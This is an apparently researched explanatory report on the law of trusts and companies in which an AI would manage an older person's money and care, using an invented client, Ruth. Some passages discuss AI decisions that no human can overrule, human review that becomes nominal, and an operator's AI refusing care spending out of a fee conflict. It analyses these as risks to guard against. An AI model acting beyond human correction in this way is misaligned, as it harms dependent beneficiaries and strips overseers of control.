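# Trusts and companies run by AI that manage a person's money and care until death

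## What the arrangement is and the legal roles it combines

People who expect to lose the ability to run their own affairs can choose in advance who will run them. Most choose a relative or a friend, and some pay a lawyer or a bank. An AI-managed trust or company would give this role to an AI system. Until the person died, the system would pay their bills, invest and spend their savings, hire and dismiss carers, and perhaps decide on medical treatment. It would act under a mandate, a set of written instructions and limits that the person decides on while they still can. A company called the operator would supply, run and update the software.

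There is no public record of an arrangement like this in operation, or of an AI system holding any of the legal roles it would combine. Trusts and powers of attorney are mostly private documents, so someone could have tried it without the public knowing.

A draft will from Abu Dhabi comes fairly close to this arrangement. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026), a mother wants her son's future guardians to consult ChatGPT before they change his school, move him to another country or agree to non-urgent medical treatment. They would give it a written record of her values and the facts of the case. They would then make their own decision and record the questions, the answers and their reasons for not following any answer. The AI would have no appointment or authority, and a human adviser would check at least once a year whether it was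 still suitable. The listed decisions all concern the child's upbringing, not money. As of October 2026, no court had registered or approved the will.

Axiom Trust, a Nevada company licensed to manage trusts for customers, has raised $11.8 million and calls itself the first "AI-native" trust company. Its software reads trust documents and monitors accounts. For each large decision, it assembles a file with the relevant clauses, the customer's history and the checks the staff must make, and experienced professionals then decide. This account comes from the company's funding announcement, so it is better evidence of the division of work between software and staff that the company wants to sell than of how well the product works.

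Simpler AI tools are already used in the home. PYMNTS's *AI Is Stepping Up to Care for the Elderly* (2026) reports on AI agents that handle medication reminders, care coordination and messages to the family. These tasks don't require legal authority over the person.

### Who would want it

The most likely customers are people ageing without close family. Good figures on them are hard to find, so reports usually use the number of people who live alone instead. ElderLawAnswers' *Older Adults Living Alone Still Need an Estate Plan* (2026) cites a figure from AARP, the American association for older people, that 21 percent of US adults aged 50 and over live alone. The article gives a share of about 27 percent for those aged 60 and over, and includes a projection that most Americans over 80 will be ageing alone by 2038.

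Its figures for people aged 75 and over are inconsistent. It gives "nearly half" for the whole group, but 43 percent for women and 24 percent for men, which implies an overall figure in the thirties.

Living alone is also only a rough guide to having nobody to help, since a widow who lives alone may have three attentive children and a married man may have no relatives except his wife. In the Los Angeles Times column *How can the elderly get help paying their bills?* (2026), one such man asks Liz Weston whom he could hire if his wife died first, because she has sons but he has no family to call on.

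Weston's answer is a fair description of the market. Daily money managers pay bills, organise records, deal with insurance paperwork and watch accounts for theft. They typically cannot take control once the client can no longer decide, unless the client has already given them legal authority to do so. A client with nobody to name can pay a professional fiduciary, who takes on such authority for a living. *When Mom Can’t Live at Home, Does Power of Attorney Help?* comes from Fleming & Curti, a law firm whose principals include one such fiduciary, Elizabeth Friman. She serves as trustee, guardian and conservator and also winds up estates, so a client can get most of what a family would provide from one person.

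Institutions cover fewer of these roles. Venable's *National Trust Bank Charters* (2026) lists the powers federal law allows a national trust bank, including acting as trustee, executor and guardian of estates. These roles concern property, so a client of such a bank still needs someone else to talk to the doctors. New companies are also entering the property side of the business. Trust & Will (2026), an online estate-planning company, announced its own Nevada-chartered trust company in October 2026.

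People who cannot pay depend on public provision. *Guardianship Basics*, a guide to the court system for adults who can no longer make their own decisions, reports that most states fund a public guardianship programme for people with neither money nor family. ElderLawAnswers' older *What Can I Do if There Is No One to Replace Me* (2017) is less encouraging. It answers a reader who was managing the affairs of a friend with dementia, could not go on, and knew nobody willing to take over. It says that there is "no obvious solution", that public guardians serve a few parts of the country, and that some attorneys will do the job for a fee.

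These people lack someone to hold authority, and Axiom Trust and the will from Abu Dhabi both leave that role to humans. Software that only does the paperwork would make a professional fiduciary cheaper or quicker but would not replace one.

Ruth, an invented example, is 78, lives alone, has no children and has early memory loss. She has $900,000 in savings and a pension of $30,000 a year. Her living and home-care costs are $70,000 a year, so she has to withdraw $40,000 a year from savings. In a nursing home, her costs would rise to $130,000 a year and she would have to withdraw $100,000.

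Early memory loss does not in itself deprive Ruth of capacity, the legally recognised ability to make a particular decision for oneself. Capacity depends on the decision, so she might still be able to say whom she trusts with her medical care after she has lost the ability to compare two investments. But she must create any power of attorney while she still has the capacity to do so, as a teaching document from the University of Hawaii notes. UNC School of Government's *Quick Reference Alternatives to Guardianship* (2024) makes the same point and rates powers of attorney as perhaps the most effective way to avoid a court.

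### The four roles

American law divides the management of another adult's life among four roles. Two of them use "agent" in the legal sense of a person with delegated authority, not an AI agent.

| Role | Who appoints | What it controls | When it begins and ends | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The settlor, in the trust document | Only the property in the trust | Begins when the trustee receives the property; ends under the trust's terms, or on resignation or removal; can outlast the settlor's death | The beneficiary, and a court if someone brings a case |
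| Agent under a financial power of attorney | The person, by signing the document | The money and property matters that the document lists | Begins at signing or on loss of capacity, as the person chose; ends on revocation or death | The person, and a court if someone brings a case |
| Health-care agent | The person, by signing a separate document | Treatment, choice of providers, care at home or in an institution | Usually begins when the patient cannot decide; ends on recovery, revocation or death, with exceptions such as organ donation | The patient, and a court if someone brings a case |
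| Guardian (in many states a conservator, where the powers are over money) | A court | Whatever the court order covers: personal matters, money or both | Begins with the order; ends on death, recovery or a further order | The court |

The settlor is the person who puts property into a trust and sets its terms. The trustee holds that property and must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. Ruth would be both settlor and beneficiary. Care Ecosystem's *Who Can Make Financial Decisions for Me?*, a handout for patients and families, stresses that the trustee has no power over anything the settlor leaves out of the trust. If Ruth forgets to transfer one bank account, her trustee cannot manage it.

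For that reason, the handout advises people with a trust to sign a durable power of attorney as well, which remains valid if they lose capacity. A planning guide for patients from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warns that ordinary permission to operate someone's bank account becomes invalid once that person is no longer competent, which is when Ruth would need it. The financial agent can do only what the document allows. LegalZoom's *Power of Attorney for Elderly Parents* explains that the agent cannot change a will, and that the person who granted the power can revoke it at any time while competent.

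Neither document covers government benefits. Anyone who will receive Ruth's Social Security payments for her must apply separately to become her representative payee, even if they are already her trustee or financial agent. The Department of Veterans Affairs has a similar role for its own benefits. If part of Ruth's $30,000 comes from Social Security, an arrangement that controls only her trust won't cover that part.

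The health-care agent makes medical decisions when the patient cannot. UCSF distinguishes this role from a living will, which is a written statement of a person's wishes about care such as ventilators, feeding tubes and resuscitation. A living will can guide decisions that Ruth foresaw. For any other decision, someone has to talk to the doctor that day, and state law determines who may do so.

A guardian is the only one of the four whom the person does not choose. *Guardianship Basics* calls guardianship an option of "last resort" because it takes away the person's rights. Under a full order, these include the rights to manage money, consent to treatment, marry, vote and sign contracts. Courts are therefore supposed to prefer limited orders, though they have a poor record of supervising guardians. The guardian need not be a relative. *Decision-Making Options That Are Less Restrictive Than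 Guardianship*, from the National Center on Elder Abuse, lists friends, professionals, public and private agencies, and banks where only property is at issue.

Good planning makes guardianship less likely but cannot rule it out. Care Ecosystem gives two reasons people with trusts and agents still end up in court: an agent abuses the power, or needs to do something the documents do not authorise. The second is a particular concern when drafting a mandate for an AI. If the mandate and the documents behind it do not cover selling Ruth's home, a judge may have to appoint somebody to sell it.

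When a person has both a guardian and an agent, the rules differ on who prevails. According to the legal handbook chapter *Guardianships and Conservatorships*, the agent has priority for any power that the power of attorney covers, because courts defer to the person's own earlier choice. But for health decisions in Hawaii, the University of Hawaii document ranks the court-appointed guardian first, the health-care agent second, and a surrogate whom "interested persons" choose by agreement last. Ruth has few such persons or none, so in Hawaii she would have little to fall back on if she failed to name an agent.

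England and Wales have close equivalents. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can sign one lasting power of attorney for property and another for health and welfare, and the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy for someone who has signed neither.

### Loyalty and care

People in all four roles are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act loyally and carefully for someone else. A loyal fiduciary may not use the position for their own benefit or let another interest compete with the person's. In practice, according to NCEA, this means being honest, keeping information confidential and keeping the person's money separate from one's own. A trustee who owned a home-care agency and hired it for Ruth would normally be in breach even if the care was good, unless the trust's terms or a court allowed the deal. An AI system has no money of its own, but Ruth would face the same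 conflict of interest if its operator earned a commission on the carers or insurance the system picked.

The duty of care is about competence. A careful fiduciary finds out the facts, takes advice where they lack knowledge, and records what they decided and why. *An Essential Reminder* (2026), by the law firm Appleby, gives an example from the Cayman Islands, whose trust law follows the English model. Lay trustees took no tax advice on the transfer of large shareholdings into three trusts, and the transfer triggered unintended tax liabilities. Appleby adds that amateur and professional trustees have the same fundamental duties, which is a standard statement of the law. The firm also says that professionals do better, but it sells professional services, so that view deserves somewhat less weight.

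A trustee may also hand work to others. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most states have adopted, the trustee must then take care in choosing and supervising the delegate, as *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains, and the delegate must take reasonable care in doing the work.

Neither duty determines whose idea of a good life the fiduciary should follow. NCEA requires fiduciaries to act in the person's best interest. Read strictly, that means doing what is best for the person, whatever they would have chosen, while substituted judgment means doing what the person would have chosen. A Utah committee on probate law, whose 2009 proposals appear in *Guardianship Basics*, wanted guardians to use substituted judgment except in limited circumstances. If Ruth had refused all her life to consider a nursing home, and could no longer live safely outside one, the two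 standards could lead to opposite decisions.

Duties also need someone to enforce them. Care Ecosystem lists very little oversight of the person in charge as a drawback of both living trusts and financial powers of attorney. Normally the beneficiary provides oversight by asking for accounts and suing if they are wrong. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) looks at trusts where nobody can do this, such as those for abstract purposes, pets and, as an extreme case, AI companions. She argues that trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards carrying out settlors' wishes, and that this displaces the people who hold rights and leaves trustees with more discretion. Her remedies for purpose trusts include stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much property they may tie up.

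Ruth's trust is outside Crawford's category because Ruth is a living beneficiary with full rights. But once she cannot follow an account statement and has no relative to read it for her, there is nobody to exercise those rights. Her position would then be close in practice to the one Crawford criticises, whether or not the trustee relied on an AI.

### Why a trust is not a legal person

In the common-law tradition, which includes England and nearly all US states, a trust is a relationship between people concerning property. The trustee owns the property in law, and the beneficiary has an enforceable right to have it managed for their benefit. People talk about "the trust" as if it owned things, and UCSF's guide describes a living trust as a document that sets up a "legal entity" to hold title to the assets, but both are inaccurate in this tradition. A company, by contrast, is a legal person.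 It owns its bank account, signs its own contracts, can sue and be sued, and remains the same party if every director leaves.

In *Matter of Pinnola*, a New York decision of July 2026, the judge required four things to establish a trust, namely a designated beneficiary, a designated trustee, clearly identifiable property, and actual delivery of that property with the intention of vesting legal title in the trustee (Legal 500, *How Can You Prove A Trust Agreement’s Terms*, 2026). Title passes to the trustee because the trust is not a separate party that could receive it.

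An ordinary living trust of the kind Ruth would sign is a legal relationship, not a separate legal entity. Legislatures can make exceptions. Delaware's statutory trust, mainly a business form, is a separate legal entity, and tax law treats many trusts as taxpayers.

An AI could in principle direct a company, which is a legal person and already owns the money. A trust, however, needs someone to act as trustee, who holds title to the $900,000, signs the contract with the care agency and answers if the agency sues. Ruth cannot have software serve as trustee. If she tried, a court would ordinarily appoint someone to the role.

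*Pinnola* also shows how much can depend on one person. The settlor's stepson was trustee from her death in 2017 until his own in January 2024, and afterwards nobody could find a signed copy of the trust. The lawyer who drafted it had only an unsigned version on his computer. Weston's Los Angeles Times column mentions a parent with dementia who destroyed both the trust document and the record of which lawyer had prepared it. Given her diagnosis, Ruth should leave signed copies with someone else on the day she signs.

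### Three degrees of AI control

"The AI manages her money" can describe very different situations. Suppose Ruth's care agency usually bills her $3,000 a month, but this month it sends a bill for $4,000.

- **The AI advises.** It flags the increase and drafts a query to the agency. A human trustee decides whether to pay.
- **The AI acts within limits that a human sets.** It pays routine bills itself, say up to $3,500 to suppliers on an approved list. The $4,000 bill goes to a human, who can also halt the system or change its limits.
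- **The AI decides with no human able to overrule it.** It pays the bill or refuses to, and neither Ruth nor a trustee nor the operator has the power to change the result.

Under the Abu Dhabi will, the AI only advises. Axiom Trust's software mostly advises on payments to beneficiaries too, though it does some of the clerical work. Tools that could let an AI act within limits are appearing, whether or not their makers intend that use. In July 2026 American Estate & Trust (2026) launched a software connection, still in private testing, that lets other companies' products set up and administer trusts with a Nevada-chartered directed trustee. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee has the power to tell the trustee what to do. The company records each adviser and each trust protector (a person with power to check, overrule or replace the trustee) as a separate party. Its announcement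 does not mention AI making decisions, but an AI system could in principle use the same connection.

Nobody offers a version of this arrangement in which no human can overrule the AI. The closest proposal is the "settlor-trained AI" trustee in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), a podcast summary from the law firm McGuireWoods. Settlors who want certain tax or asset-protection benefits usually cannot be their own trustees, but a program trained on their wishes might decide as they would have done. Whether its decisions would be final depends on who, if anyone, kept a power to correct them. Brown (2026) rejects AI trustees altogether and would limit AI to operational work under a human trustee.

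An AI can also gradually gain unchecked control without any change to the arrangement's documents. Family Wealth Report describes an AI that uses thousands of data points to adjust a portfolio too fast for any person to review properly, so that the human check becomes "a legal fiction". It warns that the danger is greater when the trust's terms also free the trustee from the consequences of failing to supervise the AI.

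Ruth's affairs move more slowly than a trading portfolio, and one person can easily read a few dozen payments a month. The more ordinary risk for her is that a trustee approves the list each month without reading it, because it has always been right and there is no niece who would call to complain. An arrangement's place among the three degrees therefore depends not only on whether its terms give a human a veto, but also on whether that person sees the decision in time to stop it, understands it, and would lose anything by letting a bad one through.

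## Putting an AI in charge of a trust

A trust can use an AI in four ways. A human trustee can use it as a tool, delegate the investments to it, or be required to follow its directions. The settlor can also try to make the AI the trustee, which no American state or English court currently accepts.

| Design | Who holds title | Who decides | Whom the beneficiary can sue | Does current law allow it? |
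|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trustee uses AI as a tool | The trustee | The trustee | The trustee | Yes |
| Trustee delegates investment | The trustee | The AI service on investments, within the trustee's terms; the trustee on spending | The operator for breaking those terms; the trustee for careless choice, instructions or monitoring | Yes, if the delegate is the operator; doubtful if it is the software |
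| Directed trust | The trustee | The operator, using its AI, on the matters that the trust document lists | Mainly the operator; the trustee only for willful misconduct, and in some states not even then | Yes, if the operator or another legal person holds the power |
| AI as sole trustee | Not the AI, which cannot own property | The AI, in theory | Not the AI | No |

Suppose Ruth now lives in the nursing home that costs $130,000 a year, so she draws $100,000 a year from her $900,000. She has fallen twice at night, when one carer looks after the whole floor. Her health-care agent finds a better-staffed home that charges $170,000. With the extra $40,000 a year, her savings would last about six and a half years instead of nine, ignoring investment returns and price rises. The health-care agent can choose the home but has no power over the trust's money, so somebody else must decide whether the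 trust will pay.

### A human trustee who uses AI as a tool

The AI reads both homes' contracts and inspection reports, estimates how long the money would last, and drafts a recommendation, and the trustee then decides. Trust law in the United States and England permits this arrangement. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, October 2025) argues against AI trustees but accepts AI for record-keeping, monitoring and analysis.

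Using an AI doesn't change the trustee's liability. English trustees must show the care and skill reasonable in the circumstances, and courts expect more of professionals. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), the judge held a trustee with special expertise to a higher standard than an ordinary prudent person of business. If the AI confuses the two homes' staffing figures, and the trustee refuses the move without opening the inspection reports, Ruth can sue the trustee as if the trustee had misread the figures.

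An AI that helps a trustee is still a poor fit for some parts of the job. English trustees must normally take proper advice before they invest, and Brown argues that only a licensed adviser can give it, so the AI's output would not count. The AI may also have no information about the trustee's conflicts of interest. It could recommend shares in a company that the trustee partly owns, and the trustee would be liable for the breach.

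A trustee who simply copied the AI's answer might also never have to admit it, because under *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), English trustees generally don't have to give beneficiaries their reasons for a discretionary decision. Ruth can deal with this in the trust document by requiring the trustee to record what the AI recommended on any large payment and why the trustee agreed or disagreed.

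### Delegating the investments

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee can hand investment and management work to an agent. Rhode Island General Laws' *Delegation of investment and management functions* (1996) sets out the usual rule. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the scope and terms of the work, and periodically reviewing the agent's performance. A trustee who does this is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care in following the terms, and submits to the state's courts by accepting the work.

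To choose the service with care, Ruth's trustee would check its record, its data and whether its operator earns money from the products the service picks. The instructions might require two years of care-home fees to be kept in cash or short-term bonds, limit any single holding to 5 percent, and leave any change of strategy to the trustee. The trustee would also need to monitor more than returns. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* recommends that the trustee test whether the system keeps to its limits and review updates to the model, because a system that was suitable in January may behave differently after an update in June.

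It is less clear whether the software itself can be the "agent." *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* argues that it probably can. The Act does not define the word, no state statute expressly excludes AI, and courts have looked at how trustees chose, instructed and supervised their agents. An Ohio appeals court applied just those three requirements in *O'Neill v. O'Neill* in 2006.

This argument leaves out the part of the rule about the agent. Software cannot owe a duty, accept an appointment or submit to a court. If a judge treated it as the agent anyway, a careful trustee would escape liability for its mistakes and Ruth would have no agent to sue instead. *O'Neill* and the 2005 Pennsylvania decision that the article cites with it offer little help because they are too old to have dealt with anything like a modern AI service.

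The Kansas Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions* (2024) requires a trustee who delegates to look into the agent's experience, insurance, financial stability and any professional licences. It also makes the agent liable to each beneficiary as a fiduciary would be. A company can meet these requirements, but a program has no insurance policy or balance sheet. Before delegating for the first time, the trustee must also give 30 days' written notice to every beneficiary entitled to income. Ruth is the only such beneficiary, and she may not understand the notice by then.

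English law leads to a similar result. Brown, in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, explains that the Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees authorise "any person" to act as their agent, requires them to keep the arrangement under review, and protects them if they meet their duty of care. In a later article, he argues that this "person" must be a legal person who can bear responsibility. The safe course in both countries is to appoint the operator and treat the software as the operator's equipment. The operator will usually need a licence or registration to manage investments.

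The human trustee still has to decide whether to spend an extra $40,000 a year on the better home for Ruth. This is a distribution decision, which *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* places among the core decisions a trustee should not delegate. In England, the Trustee Act's general power to delegate excludes decisions about whether and how to distribute trust property. The AI service can report how much spending the portfolio can support, and it can sell investments to raise the money. If the service broke its instructions and tied up the cash in something it couldn't sell, Ruth could sue the operator, and she could also sue the trustee if the trustee had never read a statement.

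### A trustee who must follow directions

Settlors who want the AI's decisions to bind the trustee need a directed trust. The main model law for such trusts is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017). Sixteen states had enacted it by 2023, according to the D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023* (2023). Other states have their own statutes.

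Under the uniform act, a "trust director" is anyone who is not serving as trustee but has power over the trust's investments, distributions or other administration, even if the trust document uses another title, such as adviser or protector. A director must be a person, which includes companies, non-profits, public bodies and other legal entities, but not software. A clause naming "the AI" would therefore not create a valid director, though Ruth could name the operator or a professional who uses the operator's system.

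#### What the director must do

A director has the same fiduciary duty as a trustee with the same power. For example, a director of investments must act prudently and solely in the beneficiaries' interests, according to the drafters' comments reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019). The trust document can relax these duties only as far as it could for a trustee. Under the usual American rule, no clause can excuse bad faith or reckless indifference.

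The operator holds the power to direct Ruth's spending, so if it uses its model carelessly, the operator itself commits the breach. It therefore cannot avoid liability just because the model produced the answer. By accepting the appointment, it also submits to the courts of the state whose law governs the trust.

#### What the trustee must do

The trustee must take reasonable action to carry out the direction and is not liable for doing so. "Reasonable" applies to how the trustee carries it out. In the comments' example, a trustee told to buy a security must buy it promptly and at a reasonable cost, but need not consider whether the purchase is wise. However, a trustee must not comply if doing so would be its own willful misconduct, and no clause in the trust can remove that limit. A trustee that is unsure can ask a court for instructions.

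Unless the trust document provides otherwise, the trustee also has no duty to monitor the director, or to tell the beneficiary that it would have decided differently. The trustee must still produce accounts and answer reasonable questions. The trustee and director must give each other relevant information without being asked.

Suppose the health-care agent sends the request to the operator. The operator's AI gives heavy weight to making the money last, and the operator directs the trustee not to pay. The trustee has heard about the falls and thinks the refusal is wrong. It should tell the operator about them, since they bear on the decision. If the operator still refuses, the trustee must normally comply, and it doesn't have to tell the health-care agent that it disagrees. The operator would be liable for a careless refusal, but Ruth might by then need a financial agent or guardian to bring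 the claim for her.

#### Where the drafting can go wrong

Splitting the powers can cause a different failure, leaving the trustee without the cash to make a payment. In *Shelton v. Tamposi* (2013), a New Hampshire case that the comments discuss, the trustee decided on distributions but a director controlled the investments, so the trustee could not sell any to pay a beneficiary. If Ruth's operator directed only the investments, her trustee could approve the move and then be unable to pay for it. The duty to share information would help, but a clause requiring the operator to sell enough investments to cover any approved payment would be better.

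The uniform act also treats a power to choose who receives trust property as a "power of appointment" unless the trust document specifies otherwise, a default that a lawyer could easily overlook. The holder of such a power has no fiduciary duty in using it, and the act's comments, reprinted by the Maine Legislature, apply this rule to powers over distributions. If the document gives the operator control of Ruth's spending without making the operator a fiduciary, the operator could argue that it was free to refuse the better home for almost any reason.

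Ruth's position is stronger while she still has capacity and can revoke the trust. In Maine's version, a trustee may then follow her instructions even where they contradict the trust's terms, so she could tell the trustee to pay. The document should name someone to decide when she has lost capacity. The uniform act makes this easier because a health-care professional who makes that decision in a professional role has no duty or liability under the act, unless the trust says otherwise.

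The trustee's liability depends on the state. The comments, written in 2017, list Alaska, New Hampshire, Nevada and South Dakota among the states where a trustee had no duty or liability for following a direction. Delaware, Illinois, Texas and Virginia kept liability for willful or intentional misconduct. A table from ACTEC (2019), the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, shows the same split, and lists Georgia under the willful-misconduct standard and Idaho under no liability. Utah Code's current *Duty and liability of directed trustee* (2025) follows the uniform act. Nevada's law is especially worth checking because Axiom Trust, American Estate & Trust, and Trust & Will all use Nevada trust companies.

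### An AI as sole trustee

An AI serving as sole trustee would receive the health-care agent's request, decide whether to approve it, and pay. But software cannot own the money, sign the new home's contract, or be sued. McGuireWoods concludes that current law does not seem to allow an AI trustee, because most states accept only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees.

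To get round this, the firm suggests making a limited liability company the trustee, with a human manager whom the company's operating agreement would require to follow the AI. The company could own property and Ruth could sue it. But an ordinary limited liability company is neither a bank nor a trust company, so it might need a licence or an exemption before it could act. It might also have no assets to pay damages. The firm presents the manager as a safeguard against the AI's errors, but that would work only if the agreement let the manager refuse to follow the AI's decisions.

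#### Brown's case against

Brown argues that software cannot be a trustee, a fiduciary or a delegate, or answer for a breach, because it has no legal personality. He adds that it should not have these roles anyway, because a trustee's duties depend on human judgment and conscience. He would therefore limit AI to operational tasks.

Brown's examples come from English cases. Trustees who sell property must normally get the best price, but under *Buttle v Saunders* (1950) they can sometimes refuse a higher offer. Brown suggests that the higher bidder might be in financial trouble, and that an AI set to maximise the price would miss this. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), a man entitled to 46/80 of a large block of shares asked the trustees for his portion. It would have given him control of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share, so he would have received more than 46/80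 of the value. The court had all the shares sold instead. Brown thinks current AI can't make a judgment like this.

Brown also relies on the strict rule of loyalty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child beneficiary, and the trustee took the lease for himself. The court made him give up the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease. In Brown's view, such rules are directed at the trustee's conscience, which software lacks.

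#### Li's case for

In *Artificial Fiduciaries*, Li thinks this is the wrong test. She borrows legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment, even if the judge isn't compassionate. On this view, an AI should qualify if it achieves the law's purpose for the role, whether or not it has a human conscience.

Li made the argument about company boards, where independent directors are supposed to check a company's managers but are often too close to them. She thinks an AI director, sitting alongside human ones, could be more independent. She accepts that AI has trouble with hard ethical choices, that its reasoning can be opaque, and that human directors might defer to it too much. Reyes, in *Trust Law and AI* (2024), is similarly optimistic about trusts. He argues that an AI should be able to serve as trustee of an ordinary express trust, and he rejects the claim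 that discretionary trusts are unsuited to AI trustees.

#### How well the arguments hold up

Brown is right about current law, but a legislature could change it, and Li ends by asking Delaware policymakers to allow artificial fiduciaries. The argument from legal personality therefore cannot show that an AI should never be a trustee.

His argument about judgment is weaker because he tests no AI system on the decisions he describes. The reasoning in *Duker* is quite easy to explain, and a capable system might well reproduce it if asked the right question. It is harder to know without testing whether the system would notice the problem unprompted, or notice that two falls matter more to Ruth than making her savings last about two and a half years longer.

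The argument from conscience would also rule out banks, though several of the trustees in Brown's own cases were banks. A bank has no conscience, but the law accepts it as a trustee because it can own property, be a party to a lawsuit and pay compensation. Brown could reply that people make a bank's decisions. That is a good reason to require people to be responsible for an AI, but people also run the operator, so it doesn't show that they must make each decision themselves.

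Li's argument has a different problem in Ruth's case. Human colleagues can outvote an AI on a company board, and shareholders can complain, but the AI would be Ruth's only trustee and she may be unable to follow what it does. The AI also wouldn't be independent in the way Li wants, because the operator that builds and updates it would usually earn fees from the trust.

Li's own test also counts against an AI as sole trustee. One purpose of having a trustee is to have somebody who must compensate the beneficiary for losses, and an AI with no property cannot. According to Brown, Reyes proposes using human protectors to assist the AI and contract claims to deal with programming errors. These remedies again rely on a responsible person and a company that can pay. A directed trust can already provide both, with the operator as a fiduciary director and a human or corporate trustee holding the money.

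### An AI trained to decide as the settlor would

Some settlors want the AI to reproduce their own judgment. A September 2025 McGuireWoods podcast describes a model trained on the settlor's emails, texts, journals, social media posts and answers to hypothetical questions. A later section covers how well a model can learn a person's wishes.

A model trained on the settlor is attractive because written instructions can't cover every situation. Joseph Pulitzer told his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons beyond profit. After his death it began to lose money, and the trustees and courts had to guess what he would have wanted. A model could give an answer, but it would still be a prediction. If a model of Ruth were asked about the better home, it might give weight to her decades of careful spending or to an email about her fear of falling, and she could no longer correct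 it.

The firm describes a range of roles for such a model. The most cautious is advising a human trustee, like a letter of wishes that can answer questions, and the least cautious is making most of the decisions with very little human oversight. The model could also supply a trust director's decisions, though under the uniform act a legal person would have to hold that office.

Giving the model more control increases the tax risk. Wealthy people often give property to an irrevocable trust to keep it out of their taxable estate or beyond their creditors' reach. *Empty Promises* (Cooper, 2008) states that a settlor who creates a trust for others gives up dominion and control over the property. American estate tax can still apply if the settlor kept a power to decide who benefits. A tax authority or creditor could argue that the settlor keeps that power through a model that is trained to think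 like them and whose answers bind the trustee. McGuireWoods raises this as a possibility and cites no ruling on it.

The argument would be strongest if the settlor could retrain the model or correct its answers after making the gift. If nobody could change it after that, the settlor could fairly reply that the model is close to a very detailed set of instructions, which settlors have always been free to leave. But a model can produce answers that the settlor never considered, and no one can be confident how a court would classify them. Advice that a truly independent trustee is free to reject carries less risk.

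For Ruth this is a minor problem. She would probably use a revocable living trust, which keeps her in control and gives no protection from estate tax or her own creditors anyway. Her $900,000 is also far below the federal estate-tax exemption, which is $15 million for deaths in 2026. The privacy risk matters more to her. McGuireWoods warns that training material could become part of the record in a later dispute, so years of private emails might come out in an argument over a care-home bill.

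### When nobody is accountable

A directed trust protects Ruth only if the director owes her a duty. In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026) warns that some state laws let settlors remove that duty. He describes a trust whose terms keep its existence secret from the beneficiaries, excuse the trustee from most liability, and make the investment director a non-fiduciary. The director lets an AI platform move the money with no human review. When the platform causes a loss, Erskine concludes that no one is responsible, because the director owes no fiduciary duty, the trustee was only following directions, and the AI is not a legal person.

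Delaware's statutes support most of this. Under the Delaware Code's *Advisers* (2022), a person with authority to direct a trustee is normally a fiduciary, but the trust document may provide that the adviser is not one. The Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025) lets a trust document restrict or eliminate the general laws that apply to fiduciaries. Under the Delaware Code (2024), a trustee who follows an adviser's direction is liable only for wilful misconduct.

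Delaware also defines that misconduct narrowly. The definition, quoted by the Colorado Bar Association (2018), requires intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage. It excludes negligence, gross negligence and recklessness. A trustee who never asked how the AI worked would probably not meet this definition. In *Duemler v. Wilmington Trust Co.* (2004), described in Northern Trust's *Allocating Fiduciary Responsibility*, a Delaware court protected a trustee from liability for a loss that followed an investment adviser's decision. But reported cases are rare, and the adviser in this one was a human suing over her own decision.

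Erskine's warning fits the uniform act less well, although he lists the act among his sources. Under the act, a director of investments is a fiduciary, whatever the trust document calls the role. The trustee keeps its duty to avoid willful misconduct. The drafters argue that beneficiaries have more total protection than in an ordinary trust, because the director owes a trustee's full duties and the trustee still owes a limited one. The act has gaps, including the default rule on distributions and an exception for some powers held for federal tax reasons. It also takes a director's minimum duties from the state's law on trustees, so the protection is weaker in a state that has weakened that law. Erskine reports that Tennessee has removed good faith from its list of mandatory duties.

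In Delaware, a trustee can still be sued for wilful misconduct, and there may be a contract claim against the operator, so "no one is responsible" is slightly overstated. The same gap in responsibility can arise with a human adviser, who can also be a non-fiduciary. Erskine's better point about AI is that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the results are wrong.

Ruth knows that her trust exists, so the secrecy in Erskine's example doesn't affect her at first, but losing capacity could have much the same effect. Suppose her operator charges 1 percent of the trust's assets each year. Spending an extra $40,000 a year on the better home would shrink that fee, and the operator directs the trustee to refuse. If the operator is a fiduciary, Ruth's representative can challenge the refusal as a conflict of interest. If a Delaware document has made the operator a non-fiduciary, the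 representative can't make that claim, and the trustee who carried out the refusal is probably safe from liability as well.

Her lawyer can prevent this when drafting the trust. The document should state that the operator acts as a fiduciary when it directs investments or spending, and that it is liable for ordinary carelessness. It should also require the trustee to monitor the operator and to warn a named person about decisions that look wrong. The uniform act allows a trust to add these duties, but they increase the trustee's risk, so a trustee may charge more or turn down the appointment.

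## Putting an AI in charge of a company

Unlike an AI, a company can own property and be sued in its own name, whoever makes its decisions. Ruth could therefore hand her affairs to a company in which an AI makes every decision, without the AI needing any legal rights. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood, and that a company's legal responsibility can still be traced to identifiable people.

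AI systems already run parts of ordinary businesses. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Whether a company can operate with no human in control is more contested. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already allows it. Delaware officials have drafted a new kind of company for this purpose.

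### Companies with no human owners

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts, and they set out how to run it in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how a founder could leave an LLC under the control of software alone:

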